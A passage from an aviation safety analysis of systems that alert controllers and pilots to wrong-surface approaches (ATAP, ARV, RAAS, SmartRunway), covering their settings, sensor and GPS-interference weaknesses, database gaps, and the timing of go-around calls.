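However, the alarm comes 20 seconds after the error begins, and a 140-knot aircraft covers 0.78 nautical miles in that time. If the alert region began 0.75 nautical miles from the taxiway, the aircraft would reach the pavement just before the alarm. If the region began two nautical miles out, the controller and crew would have about 31 seconds left after the alarm, and at three nautical miles they would have about 57. For an aircraft flying at 70 knots, a two-mile region would leave them about 83 seconds.

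The tower alert can miss a late error. A pilot who swings from the runway to the taxiway 15 seconds before touchdown never meets the 20-second condition, however long the region is. SmartRunway's taxiway caution could still sound, because its height band begins at 250 feet, about 16 seconds before the threshold on a normal descent. The tower alert is suited to catching pilots who line up with the wrong surface early, and the cockpit caution adds another check near the ground.

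Honolulu's figures probably don't suit every airport, because taxiway spacing and arrival paths differ. FAA (2020), a report to Congress, lists the airports that had ATAP at the time but gives no height limit or time requirement for any of them. The 0.75-mile estimate for Atlanta could fit Honolulu's rule, but only if it refers to the point where the alarm sounds. In that case, a jet would have had to line up with the taxiway about 1.5 miles out.

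Helicopters are a particular problem at Honolulu because they do not need a runway and may safely line up with a taxiway during an approach. According to the notice, ATAP would cause more "nuisance" go-arounds for helicopters. The system has a way to suppress inadvertent helicopter alerts, but the notice said some would probably still get through.

It also warned that controllers have to send away a helicopter carrying a critically ill patient if the taxiway alarm sounds, even though they do not want to. A nuisance alert in the tower can therefore delay a flight, whereas a pilot can continue after a nuisance caution in the cockpit.

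### Coverage in front of the taxiway

ATAP can check an aircraft only while the sensors are tracking it, and sensor coverage designed around runways may not extend to the approach path of a taxiway. An Air Canada jet flew through such a gap while approaching San Francisco in 2017. According to East Bay Times' *NTSB finds ‘blind spot’ in SFO radar after near-disaster*, the jet was lined up with taxiway C from three miles out. When it was less than a mile away, it disappeared from the controller's ASSC display for about 12 seconds because it was too far right of the runway's approach path. It reappeared as it passed over the first of the waiting aircraft.

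The gap in the track seems unlikely to have prevented an alarm, though the newspaper suggested it may have. No US airport had ATAP until the following year, and the safety logic of the time was designed to detect runway collisions. A complete track would still have given the controller a better chance of noticing the jet on the display.

The FAA later enlarged the ASSC coverage area at San Francisco to include the approach to the taxiway. A similar coverage gap could matter more for an alert with a time requirement than it did in 2017, because the 20 seconds may have to start again if the software drops a track and starts a new one when the aircraft reappears.

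The FAA has also given controllers a simpler aid. Both ASDE-X and STARS can display extended runway centrelines, which are lines drawn outward from each runway along its approach path. These make it easier to see when an aircraft is off the line, but only if the controller is looking at the display.

### Settings that staff can change

FAA rules require towers to run the safety logic in "full core alert" configuration, which keeps all the main alerts active. The supervisor or controller-in-charge must set the correct runway configuration, tell all working controllers about any change, and record it in the facility's log. The checklist includes pressing a test button to make sure the alarm sounds and the speaker is loud enough.

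Staff can change the logic in several ways, mostly to reduce unwanted alerts. The next table combines the current rules with the FAA's *Safety Logic Systems Procedures for Airport Surface Detection Equipment* (2007), a notice describing what two of the settings disable.

| Setting | Purpose | Protection given up |
|---|---|---|
| Runway configuration | Match the logic to the runways in use | None if correct; predictions may be wrong if it is out of date |
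| Closed-runway entry | Produce alerts for traffic using a closed runway | None |
| Inhibit area | Suppress alerts caused by construction | Alerts in the marked area |
| Rain configuration | Reduce false alerts from rain on radar | No core alerts on ASDE-X or ASSC |
| Limited configuration | Stop persistent false alerts | All alerts except those for arrivals and departures on a closed runway |
| Radar-only mode | Keep the system running after other sensors fail | Aircraft labels on the display |
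| Dropped track or inhibited target | Remove a false target, or a real one likely to cause a nuisance alert | All safety logic alerts for that target |

Entering a runway as closed does not reduce protection, but it depends on staff making the entry. Under the rules, they should do so when a runway becomes unavailable "for an extended period of time". A tower could therefore skip the entry for a short closure, and the safety logic would then have no record that the runway was out of use.

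Limited configuration removes the most protection. The FAA allows it only as a temporary measure against false alerts with a continuous or repeating cause, such as reflections from the same building. Each supervisor decides what counts as persistent, and must record the reason and tell the technicians. The list of alerts that stay on comes from the 2007 notice, 11 years before ATAP. If later software kept the same rule, limited configuration would switch off taxiway alerts too. The current rules don't settle this, because they neither list the remaining alerts nor specify whether ATAP belongs to the core set.

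In rain configuration, ASDE-X keeps all its core alerts, but the Airport Movement Area Safety System, an older safety logic that uses only surface radar, keeps only the alert for arrivals to a closed runway. This supports combining sensors, because multilateration and ADS-B can confirm or rule out a target that rain has made doubtful on radar.

Radar-only mode starts automatically if the system loses both multilateration and ADS-B, or loses ADS-B at a site without multilateration. ASDE-X originally went offline if either multilateration or surface radar was unavailable, according to an FAA notice that introduced the mode. By 2017, the mode also covered ASSC, and it kept full core alerts but not the data blocks that identify each aircraft (FAA, 2017). A controller who receives an alert in this mode has to work out which aircraft it concerns before calling the pilot.

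Suppressing individual targets carries a different risk. The FAA's *Section 6. Airport Surface Detection Procedures* lets controllers temporarily drop a track, removing it from the display and the safety logic, after they see from the tower that nothing is there or a pilot or vehicle driver confirms it. An air traffic manager may also exclude a real aircraft or vehicle that is likely to cause nuisance alerts. If that aircraft then lines up with the wrong surface, the safety logic will not generate an alert.

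Towers with access to inhibit areas must use them to manage construction alerts. Towers without access must ask the FAA's engineers for help 30 to 45 days before construction starts, and changes to the airport map need the same notice. An inhibit area that overlaps a protected taxiway's alert region could block the taxiway alert as well as the construction alerts, depending on how the software applies it. Pilots are also more likely to choose the wrong surface during construction because of temporary closures and unfamiliar layouts.

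### Track faults at Dallas/Fort Worth

Even with the right settings, the safety logic depends on the quality of the tracks. Gertz and Grappel reported that errors in data from an early ASDE-X installation at Dallas/Fort Worth were wrongly switching on the Runway Status Lights they were testing. These red lights in the pavement warn pilots and drivers to stay off a runway in use.

They listed seven faults: false tracks, tracks that jumped to the wrong place, single aircraft with modern transponders split into two tracks, the same split for aircraft with older transponders, invalid altitudes, invalid velocities, and spurious tracks with the transponder code 0607. The causes included faulty equipment on individual aircraft, problems in particular sensors, and errors in the software that merged the data.

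Any of these errors could disrupt a test like ATAP's. A jump could shift an aircraft's track from the taxiway's approach path to the runway's. A split could divide 20 seconds of alignment between two tracks, with neither lasting long enough to trigger an alert. A wrong altitude could make a low aircraft appear to be above 3,000 feet, and a false track could trigger an alert with no aircraft there.

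The laboratory's remedy was a filter between ASDE-X and the lights. It graded each report as false, probably false, probably real or real. The filter rejected a "probably false" report unless surface radar supported it, and accepted a "probably real" one unless surface radar showed nothing at the reported location.

One check compared the receivers that had picked up a signal with those that normally picked up aircraft at that spot. The team divided the airport into 30-metre squares and counted how often each receiver contributed to a position in each square. If a position came from an unlikely set of receivers, the filter treated it as more likely to be a reflection. The counts took 44 days of data to stabilise.

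Another check rejected multilateration reports whose smoothed position was more than 200 metres (about 656 feet) from the raw one, if the track had updated within the past five seconds. The Air Canada jet at San Francisco was about 500 feet to the right of its runway, so a track could be wrong by more than the distance between a runway and a taxiway and still pass this check. The check was designed for runway lights, and other checks in the filter might have caught the error, but a taxiway alert needs better sideways accuracy.

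In testing, the filter removed the known false activations, and the team saw no loss of real tracks in the areas that mattered. The results show ways fused tracking can fail, but they come from one airport and software from 2005, so they are little help in estimating how often current systems fail.

### How ARV checks the assigned runway

ARV is part of the STARS software, so it does not need surface radar or multilateration. According to the FAA's portfolio of surface safety tools, controllers cannot use ARV at an airport until the agency has prepared a site adaptation, a set of local data that reflects the airport's runways and procedures. The adaptation can also account for arrival routes, according to the FAA's information sheet. On some routes, aircraft turn towards the runway late, so a standard zone could produce alerts for pilots on the correct path.

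A terminal radar antenna typically takes about five seconds to turn once, and a 140-knot aircraft travels nearly 1,200 feet in that time. The radar's sideways accuracy also gets worse with distance. An error of 0.1 degrees in bearing amounts to about 53 feet at five nautical miles and 106 feet at ten. Such errors are harmless when the choice is between two airports, but they reduce the margin for telling close parallel runways apart. STARS can also use ADS-B reports, which arrive more often.

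ARV can warn more people than ATAP. According to the FAA's glossary for pilots and controllers, ARV alerts go to controllers in the tower, the approach control facility, or both. Approach controllers handle arrivals before the tower does, so an alert on their displays could lead to a correction while the aircraft is still some distance from the airport.

For the wrong-runway check, ARV needs the one item that RAAS, SmartRunway and ATAP do without, the intended runway.

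How ARV gets the assigned runway is only partly documented. The function uses flight data, but controllers give landing clearances by voice, so a runway assigned only by radio is not in the computer. Someone has to enter it, or the software has to take the runway from a flight plan or from the runways in use that day. The FAA's descriptions don't specify which happens, or what a controller must do after changing a runway by radio. If the stored runway is out of date, ARV could alert controllers to a pilot who is following the latest instruction and fail to alert them to one who has missed it.

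The information sheet gives no reason why its airport lacks a wrong-runway check. Uncertainty about runway assignments might explain it, or, more simply, the airport may have no second runway that pilots could confuse with the first. The other checks also depend on local conditions. For example, protection against landing at the wrong airport is worth setting up only if another airfield lies near the approach path.

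A list of ARV airports therefore does not show what protection a pilot has at each one.

### How many airports have each alert, and what they cost

ATAP spread from one airport in 2018 to 43 by March 2023, a figure reported in Axios' *Airports get new tech to prevent off-runway landings* (2023). The rollout was slower than the FAA had planned. The agency's November 2020 report to Congress lists 12 airports with ATAP. An apparently older passage in the report gives a count of ten, with the 35 busiest commercial airports expected to have it by mid-2020. Epstein (2023), in *New Radar Software Protects Against Taxiway Landings*, describes the rollout as complete. The FAA lists 44 airports with surface surveillance, 35 with ASDE-X and nine with ASSC, so ATAP covers almost all the sites that could run it.

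ARV started at fewer airports but is planned for more. When FAA (2024) announced it that March, towers were using it for 13 airports, from Austin's international airport to small fields such as Branson West Municipal in Missouri. SKYbrary's *Approach Runway Verification (ARV)* (2025) reported that the number had reached "dozens" in September 2025 and that the FAA was aiming for more than 500.

| | ATAP | ARV |
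|---|---|---|
| Host system | ASDE-X or ASSC | STARS |
| Errors covered | Taxiway approaches | Up to four kinds, depending on the airport |
| Uses the intended runway | No | Yes, where the wrong-runway check is active |
| Airports | 43 (March 2023) | 13 (March 2024), "dozens" (September 2025) |

None of the 13 airports appears on the FAA's lists of ASDE-X and ASSC sites, so the first ARV installations brought tower alerts to airports that had none, while the largest airports still had only ATAP. Many of the largest airports have parallel runways, and ATAP gives no alert when an aircraft lines up with the wrong one. If another aircraft is on that runway, the ordinary safety logic may predict a collision, but an approach to an empty parallel runway would go undetected. The FAA intends to make ARV available at selected airports within every STARS facility, which could provide the missing alerts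 if the selection includes large airports and the wrong-runway check is active there.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) seems to have treated the gap as less important. CAST's *Ground-Based Technologies* (2022) set out two actions on tower technology: list the available systems and decide which airports needed them most. The team closed both in August 2022, citing current and planned installations at all ASDE-X and ASSC airports. ATAP does not detect wrong-runway approaches, the most common error in the team's data.

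The same document estimates a cost of $1,045,000 per facility:

- $728,000 for electronics, displays and technical support
- $113,000 for designing and installing cables, power and other infrastructure
- $124,000 for telecommunications, including the first two years of service
- $80,000 for overheads

This is a sample estimate for installing STARS, which would make ARV possible. It overstates the cost of adding ARV where STARS is already running, because the software includes the function and the remaining work is mainly site adaptation. Multiplying the estimate by 500 airports gives about $520 million, a poor forecast of the programme's cost because many facilities already have STARS and one facility can serve several airports.

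The FAA's Surface Awareness Initiative uses ADS-B to show controllers surface traffic at airports without ASDE-X or ASSC. AirPro News' *FAA Activates 100th Surface Awareness Initiative System* (2026) reports that the FAA reached the 100th of 220 planned installations in September 2026. The display may help a controller notice a problem, but the FAA describes it as a way to see traffic and does not mention alerts for misaligned arrivals.

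### European tower systems

European airports use advanced surface movement guidance and control systems, which combine several sensors into a map of airport traffic. Their second level of service adds automatic alerts. *Improved surface operations technologies and procedures*, from the Dutch national aerospace research centre NLR, lists two groups of conflicts at this level: runway conflicts caused by aircraft or vehicles, and aircraft entering a restricted area such as a closed taxiway or runway.

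Neither group matches ATAP, because an aircraft about to land on an open taxiway is not in conflict with anything on a runway or entering a closed area. The second group overlaps with the closed-runway check in ARV, but NLR presents these alerts as protection against dangerous movements on the ground, while ARV checks aircraft still in the air. An airport that meets only this level would have no equivalent of the US taxiway alert. Individual European airports may have gone further, since the list describes one level of service and not everything a supplier can install.

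## Errors in position, maps and the intended runway

An alert that works as designed can still be wrong if it relies on a false position, an old map or an outdated runway assignment. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advised the FAA on cockpit alerts in 2024, called these alerts "highly dependent on GPS". It warned that a compromised GPS signal could lead to inaccurate information and alerts, and it called up-to-date databases critical. The committee listed both points as matters for awareness, separate from its numbered recommendations, and proposed no specific remedy for either.

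An error in the aircraft's position, the airport map or the intended runway can prevent an alert when a crew is approaching the wrong surface, or trigger a false alert when the crew is approaching the right one.

### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position, altitude or time. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight operations staff, attributes almost all the spoofing that affects civil aircraft to conflict zones, where military units use it mainly against drones (*Technical Guide GPS Spoofing*, 2024). The group found no evidence that anyone was deliberately targeting airliners.

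Jamming mostly silences alerts, because a crew that loses the satellite signal also loses the runway callouts and the taxiway caution. The airline trade association IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) lists the loss of runway awareness tools among the possible consequences. Crews usually notice jamming because other systems fail at the same time, but on most aircraft they get no message that RAAS has stopped.

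The effect of spoofing depends on how far the false position is from the true one. OPSGROUP reported that in the summer of 2024, aircraft around Cyprus, including some approaching Larnaca, mostly received false positions at Beirut, more than 100 miles away. An EGPWS computer using such a position would find no Larnaca runway within three nautical miles, so it would make no callout. It could also give a false taxiway caution. Because the false position would match no stored runway, a crew landing on the correct runway at Larnaca could hear "Caution taxiway" unless another check in the computer had already rejected the position.

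A small position error is harder to notice than a large one. Suppose a controller has cleared a crew for runway 18R, but the aircraft is on the centreline of 18L, 750 feet from the centreline of 18R. If the measured position is wrong by 750 feet towards 18R, RAAS announces "Approaching one-eight right", the name the crew expects. If the error is 375 feet, the measured position falls between the two callout zones and the crew hears nothing.

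Deliberate spoofing is unlikely to cause such a small shift at present. A spoofer must know a receiver's position and velocity accurately, and match the counterfeit signals to the real ones, to drag the receiver gently off course. OPSGROUP reports that civil aircraft are not encountering this kind of attack. However, Honeywell's *In GPS denial* describes false positions between a few yards and tens of miles from the true one.

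*Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, notes that RAAS also uses satellite-derived altitude. The runway callout plays only within a set height band, so a false altitude could suppress it even when the horizontal position is correct.

### Why the computer accepts a false position

Satellite receivers check for bad signals with a built-in test called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. The receiver calculates its position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time. If the remaining signals agree much better when one particular satellite is left out, that satellite is probably faulty. With ten satellites, this takes ten calculations, while searching for any three faulty satellites would take 120.

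Engineers designed the test to find a single broken satellite. If all the signals are counterfeit and agree with each other, every calculation gives the same false position, so there is no outlier to detect.

An aircraft's runway alerts can be wrong even when its main navigation is correct. Many flight management systems combine the satellite position with ground radio beacons and inertial sensors, which track movement from accelerations and rotations. EGPWS uses the raw satellite position for its predictive terrain warnings, according to *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. Crews can tell the flight management system to ignore GPS, but *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) warns that this does not protect EGPWS. A pilot could therefore see the aircraft in the right place on the navigation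 display while RAAS, which runs in the EGPWS computer, uses a position in another country.

The fault can also outlast the interference. Receivers store data about the satellites' orbits, and a spoofer's false data may carry an expiry date far in the future. The receiver can then go on calculating wrong positions from genuine signals. OPSGROUP considers a full restart the only way to be sure the receiver is reliable again. Its workgroup names degraded ground proximity warning as the greatest safety concern, because the system does not work correctly after spoofing, even once GPS returns. The UN aviation agency ICAO has posted the workgroup's full report.

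In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. A jet cruising at 450 knots covers 225 nautical miles in that time, so it can still have the error when it reaches an airport with no interference. IFALPA warns that the effects of spoofing may appear on an aircraft's next flight.

### How often interference happens

IATA's data-sharing programme, which covers more than 300 operators, recorded 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional, but nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of 2024.

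These figures count lost signals, so they are of little use for measuring spoofing, in which the receiver still has a signal to use. OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing affected 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. CANSO, citing the same workgroup, reports a rise from 300 to more than 3,000 incidents a day, but that count includes jamming. For spoofing alone, 1,500 is the better figure, and it is roughly consistent with OPSGROUP's total of 41,000 spoofed flights in the month to mid-August.

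A position error affects runway alerts only if it is still present near the ground. CANSO describes one region beside a conflict zone where controllers filed 2,653 interference reports in 2024. They classed 799 as spoofing, and 381 of those occurred on the ground or no higher than about 11,000 feet. Ground proximity warnings sounded in 32 of the 2,653 cases. The true numbers are probably higher because reporting procedures were unclear.

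Interference is likely to cause many more false alerts on correct approaches than missed alerts on wrong-surface approaches. A false position is enough to cause a false alert, but it can hide a wrong-surface approach only if the crew is also misaligned at the time.

False alerts near an airport are themselves dangerous. CANSO describes an event in April 2024 that it attributes to satellite interference. An aircraft with clearance to land was turning onto final approach at 1,800 feet in clear weather when its crew responded to a ground proximity warning. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published go-around procedure stopped at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft was above them.

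### Advice to crews and planned fixes

Users may be unable to identify or deselect a false GPS signal, according to the FAA's April 2024 briefing *GPS Interference*. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, adds that no specific cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

Most official advice is therefore to check the satellite position against another source. EASA wants crews to monitor their position with ground-based aids when possible, compare satellite time with other clocks, and follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft type. In its manual for pilots, the FAA also recommends verifying position with conventional radio aids. It issued a separate interference guide in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months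 After First Release*, the FAA emphasises ground-based approaches in the guide and tells pilots to report suspected interference to controllers immediately.

IFALPA asks crews to consider that a terrain warning may be false or may fail to sound when it is needed. It also asks them to record interference in the aircraft's technical log so that maintenance staff can reset the equipment.

The instrument landing system is a particularly useful cross-check against a wrong-surface approach. Its ground transmitters define a path along one runway's centreline, so the cockpit instruments show a sideways deviation if the aircraft is lined up with the parallel taxiway, even if its satellite position is wrong. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team recommended backing up visual approaches with an available instrument procedure. This backup works only if the crew selects the procedure for the correct runway.

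Honeywell plans EGPWS software that would reject spoofed positions and let the forward-looking terrain functions use other navigation sources. Carey (2025) reported in *GPS Jamming, Spoofing Fixes Still ‘Years Away’* that improvements to the current EGPWS model were due in 2026, while better receivers were still years off. Honeywell does not mention runway callouts in its description. Rejecting a false position could prevent a false taxiway caution, but RAAS would still need a good position to name a runway.

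### Position errors that reach the tower

ADS-B transmits the position calculated by the aircraft's satellite receiver, so an error in that position also reaches the tower. CANSO notes that ADS-B takes no input from alternative navigation systems, and the FAA's pilot manual describes GPS as ADS-B's only source of aircraft position. One corrupted receiver can therefore give a false position to both the EGPWS in the cockpit and a tower display that relies on ADS-B. Boeing (2026) lists erroneous position, spurious EGPWS alerts and loss of ADS-B among the observed effects of interference.

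Each ADS-B transmission includes ratings of the position's accuracy and integrity, and a poor rating may reveal a position error. However, counterfeit signals may not produce a poor rating if they are consistent with one another, and that consistency also lets them pass the receiver's own test.

Other tower sensors measure the aircraft's position for themselves, but some of them use satellite signals to keep time:

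| Sensor | How it locates the aircraft | Relies on the aircraft's satellite position? | Use of satellite time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface radar | Radio echo | No | In some radars |
| Terminal radar | Echo or transponder reply | No | In some radars |
| Multilateration | Arrival times at several receivers | No | In most systems |
| ADS-B | The aircraft's own report | Yes | Through the aircraft's receiver |

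Multilateration requires synchronized ground clocks, because an error in one clock shifts the computed position, as a reflected signal does. An equal error in every clock would cancel out. CANSO warns that in radars that use satellite time, a corrupted clock can make the tracks unavailable.

Interference can upset these clocks only if it reaches the airport. Radar and multilateration at the destination still correctly locate an aircraft whose receiver was spoofed hours earlier in another region, which is a good reason to keep them. The FAA (2026) says it is retaining primary radar, which uses echoes, and secondary radar, which uses transponder replies, to cover ADS-B outages during GPS disruption.

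Software that combines several sensors can easily reject an ADS-B position 100 miles from the radar track. But an error of 100 feet may be no larger than the radar's own error several miles out, so the combined track could shift towards the false position, depending on how the software weights each source. The Surface Awareness Initiative has less protection against these errors because its display of airport traffic relies on ADS-B.

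One remedy would be to transmit a blend of satellite and inertial positions. Honeywell reports that participants at a European workshop on resilient navigation supported this.

### Outdated and incomplete runway maps

Aviation authorities publish most planned runway changes on a 28-day cycle, and airlines update their flight management databases to match. Operators also have to update the EGPWS database, which is a separate product. Even an up-to-date EGPWS database cannot track a runway that closes for one night, so airports announce such closures in notices to pilots.

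Some older units may stop receiving updates. Honeywell set 30 April 2026 as the end of terrain database renewals for the Mark V, an EGPWS model that went out of production in 2014. It allowed exceptions, including one for operators with an approved plan to move to the replacement model. The announcement refers only to terrain, but if the same subscription includes the runway records, any aircraft that keeps a Mark V without an exception will fly with runway records that are no longer updated.

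The effects of an old map depend on what has changed at the airport. The following cases apply the RAAS and SmartRunway tests to an outdated or incomplete database, assuming the surfaces are far enough apart for the tests to distinguish them.

| Change or gap | Crew on the correct surface | Crew on a wrong surface |
|---|---|---|
| New runway missing from the database | No callout, then a false taxiway caution | An older parallel runway gets its usual callout |
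| Old runway converted to a taxiway | Normal callout for another runway | The taxiway gets a runway's name and no caution |
| Runway 17 renumbered 18 | Callout gives the old number | A caution still sounds over a taxiway |
| Taxiway in use as a temporary runway | Taxiway caution on an authorised landing | The closed main runway gets its usual callout |
| Airport missing from the database | No runway name | No runway name |

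Adding a runway can also change the names of its neighbours. Suppose an airport has runways 18L and 18R and builds a third to the west. The new runway becomes 18R, and the old 18R becomes 18C, for centre. An outdated database still lists the old runway as 18R and doesn't include the new one. If a crew cleared for the new 18R lines up with 18C by mistake, RAAS announces the runway name the crew expects. A crew that correctly lines up with the new runway hears no runway name and then gets the alert "Caution taxiway".

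Published accounts of specific flights where a bad runway record caused an alert are hard to find. The strongest evidence is still the warning in Honeywell's pilot's guide about take-offs from newly built runways, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

When a taxiway serves as a temporary runway, tower alerts have the same problem as cockpit alerts. If ATAP protects that taxiway, staff must change the settings or expect alarms for authorised landings.

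RAAS protects less well against landing at the wrong airport when that airport is missing from its database. If a crew lines up with a small airfield that RAAS does not cover, the only clue is the absence of a callout, which busy pilots may not notice.

Many pilots also use tablet computers with airport maps. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee considered the tablets acceptable for general awareness but unsuitable for alerts. It pointed out that they depend on uncertified GPS and that no industry standard governs how current their databases must be.

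Tower systems use their own maps, so a mistake Honeywell makes when compiling its database does not affect ATAP or ARV. An error in the airport's published survey could affect both cockpit and tower systems if their suppliers used that survey.

### Comparing the runway ahead with the intended one

A cockpit system could detect a wrong-runway approach by adding one comparison to the alignment test:

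1. Read the landing runway from the flight management system.
2. Use the aircraft's position and track to find which stored runway it is approaching.
3. If the two differ for long enough to rule out a brief crossing, alert the crew.

The "Runway Disagree" alert already makes this comparison for take-off. The advisory committee's 2024 list of cockpit technology contains no equivalent for approach, and the landing version mentioned earlier exists only as a patent.

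The wording of the NTSB's 2018 safety recommendations is consistent with this. The board asked the FAA to require alerts for aircraft not aligned with a runway. It asked the FAA to work with manufacturers to develop the technology before requiring alerts about the *intended* runway.

The comparison is easier to use before take-off, when the aircraft is stationary and the crew can correct a wrong entry. On approach, the crew may have only a minute or two. An aircraft descending through 1,500 feet on a standard three-degree path at 140 knots is about two minutes from the runway. If a controller offers the parallel runway at that point, the pilots may reasonably keep looking outside instead of updating the computer.

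### A late runway change that nobody enters

Suppose a crew has programmed 18L and the controller then changes the landing runway to 18R by radio. The crew reads back the change but does not enter it. The comparison then triggers an alert if the pilots correctly approach 18R, but gives no alert if they continue to 18L out of habit, because 18L is still the programmed runway.

The tower's ARV has the same problem where its wrong-runway check is active, because its stored runway assignment may also be out of date. The table compares the two checks for an aircraft whose latest clearance is for 18R.

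| What happened | Runway in cockpit computer | Runway in tower data | Aircraft lined up with | Cockpit comparison | ARV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both entries correct, pilot picks the wrong runway | 18R | 18R | 18L | Alert | Alert |
| Crew programmed the wrong runway | 18L | 18R | 18L | Silent | Alert |
| Late change not entered, crew misses it | 18L | 18L | 18L | Silent | Silent |
| Late change not entered, crew follows it | 18L | 18L | 18R | False alert | False alert |

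The tower can catch a crew's programming mistake because it has a separate record of the intended runway. If the runway is changed by radio and the change isn't entered in either system, both records are out of date, even though the systems share no equipment. The separate record also helps when a pilot mishears the runway and the controller misses the incorrect readback. The crew may program and fly to the wrong runway, but the tower's data can still hold the right one. Errors in reading back clearances and hearing those readbacks were among the leading controller errors in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's study.

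The same study is evidence against relying on the cockpit comparison alone. Wrong computer entries and late runway changes, which make the comparison fail, were also common in misaligned approaches. In a hypothetical case where 40 of every 100 wrong-runway approaches followed a wrong or outdated entry, the comparison could catch at most 60.

False alerts could be a larger problem. Suppose that once in every 1,000 flights, a crew correctly lands on a runway it has not programmed. Airline crews line up incorrectly about once in 156,088 flights, so the comparison would produce about 156 false alerts for each incorrect line-up. A designer could reduce the problem by using a quiet message instead of a caution, or by letting the crew confirm a runway change with one button.

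RAAS's spoken runway name would be a useful companion to the automatic comparison, because it does not depend on what the crew has entered.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also proposed procedures to help pilots remember the intended runway. One is a callout of the assigned runway at 1,000 feet. Another follows a scheme at Salt Lake City, where crews learn the likely main and backup landing runways in advance. A crew that has prepared for both runways has less to do when the controller changes from one to the other.

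## From alert to go-around

A correct alert helps only if the crew goes around in time. A jet on approach at 140 knots covers about 236 feet per second and, on a standard three-degree path, descends about 12 feet per second. At a height of 250 feet, it is about 20 seconds from the aiming point, where the descent path meets the ground. At 200 feet, it is about 16 seconds away. It crosses the threshold at a height of around 50 feet, about four seconds before the aiming point.

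### How the seconds run out

SmartRunway's taxiway caution first sounds at 250 feet, when the jet is about 16 seconds from the threshold or the matching point on a parallel taxiway. *Using a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information with Indications and Alerts* (Moertl and McGarry, 2011) found that airline pilots in a simulator moved the throttles an average of 4.8 seconds after an alert on arrivals. A jet descends about 60 feet in that time, so the crew would begin the go-around at about 190 feet, with 11 seconds left. Airline crews train for go-arounds from about this height, because 200 feet is the decision height on many instrument approaches.

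The tower alert involves more steps, because the controller has to radio the crew before they can respond. Under the Honolulu settings, ATAP sounds only after an aircraft has been lined up with a taxiway for 20 seconds. A jet that lines up one nautical mile out is about 26 seconds from the threshold, so the controller and crew have about six seconds to act after the alarm. If it lines up five nautical miles out, they have 109 seconds, provided the alert region extends that far.

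The table covers both jets and includes an assumed three seconds for the controller to assess the alarm and two to say the call sign and "go-around". The five seconds for the crew is the simulator average, rounded up.

| Step | Jet lines up 1 nautical mile out | Jet lines up 5 nautical miles out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines up with the taxiway | 26 seconds before the threshold | 129 seconds before |
| Alarm sounds in the tower | 6 seconds before | 109 seconds before |
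| Controller starts to speak | 3 seconds before | 106 seconds before |
| Crew has heard "go-around" | 1 second before | 104 seconds before |
| Crew moves the throttles | 4 seconds after | 99 seconds before |

In the one-mile case, the crew acts at about the time the wheels would touch the ground. By then the jet is nearly 1,000 feet past the threshold and has already passed over or hit anything waiting at the start of the taxiway. In the five-mile case, the crew begins the go-around at a height of nearly 1,300 feet.

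On these assumptions, the crew moves the throttles 30 seconds after lining up, so a jet must line up at least 1.2 nautical miles out for the crew to act before reaching the threshold. A light aircraft at 70 knots needs half that distance.

If a jet lines up with the taxiway about 1.4 nautical miles out, the cockpit caution and the tower alarm sound at roughly the same time, 16 seconds before the jet reaches the threshold. The tower alarm sounds first if the jet lines up farther out. The cockpit caution sounds first if the jet lines up closer in, by about ten seconds when it does so one mile out.

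### What US controllers must do

According to the FAA's *Airport Surface Detection Procedures*, a controller who gets any safety logic alert must immediately assess the situation by eye and on the display. If the alert is a warning that an arrival is heading for a taxiway, the controller must then order a go-around. The same applies to most warnings about arrivals that have not yet reached the runway threshold, although a controller may disregard one caused by a known formation flight crossing the threshold. For alerts that the rules do not list, controllers use their judgement.

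At Honolulu, controllers must also put the aircraft back into the arrival queue. FAASTeam attributed this to the pilot's "loss of situational awareness", meaning the pilot no longer knows where the aircraft is.

Requiring a go-around after an alert is strict for a jet with 109 seconds left, since a short radio call might be enough to move it across to the runway. But a fixed response means the controller doesn't have to weigh options when only six seconds remain. It also avoids relying on a pilot who has just mistaken a taxiway for a runway to find the right surface on the second try.

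A different rule applies when a controller notices the error without an alarm. Under the FAA's *Arrival Procedures and Separation*, the controller must tell the pilot about the misalignment and issue an instruction or a new clearance. If time permits, the controller may instead ask the pilot to verify the alignment, then issue instructions as necessary. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), which updated the controllers' rulebook in July, lists no change to this rule or the one on alarms.

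The rule on noticed errors probably also covers ARV alerts, because ARV is separate from the surface safety logic and an alert makes the controller aware of the misalignment.

Asking the pilot to verify the runway is the weaker response. Most pilots in these events read back the assigned runway correctly, and a pilot who believes it is the runway ahead can answer yes without looking again.

Word order in the radio call also matters. The FAA's *Landing Clearance (Wrong Surface Landings)* (2019), a notice to controllers, includes the example "American sixty three, go-around, you appear to be aligned with a taxiway." The instruction comes before the reason, so the crew can act after the first few words. At three words a second, giving the reason first would delay the instruction by nearly three seconds, during which a jet travels more than 600 feet.

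In another example in the notice, the controller tells the pilot that the aircraft appears to be aligned with runway 27L and then clears it to land there. This suits a wrong-runway approach when the other runway is free, because the pilot does not have to manoeuvre near the ground. A controller could not use this clearance for an approach to a taxiway with aircraft on it.

### Controllers who said nothing

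The FAA issued the 2019 notice because its review of wrong-surface landings found a trend of controller inaction, particularly when the aircraft was between one mile out and the threshold. The controllers often explained that the aircraft was in a "critical phase of flight" and that they felt it best not to issue instructions. In other cases, controllers saw an aircraft lined up with the wrong runway and neither cleared it to land nor told it to go around. The FAA called the inaction unacceptable and required controllers to respond. The notice gives no count of these cases.

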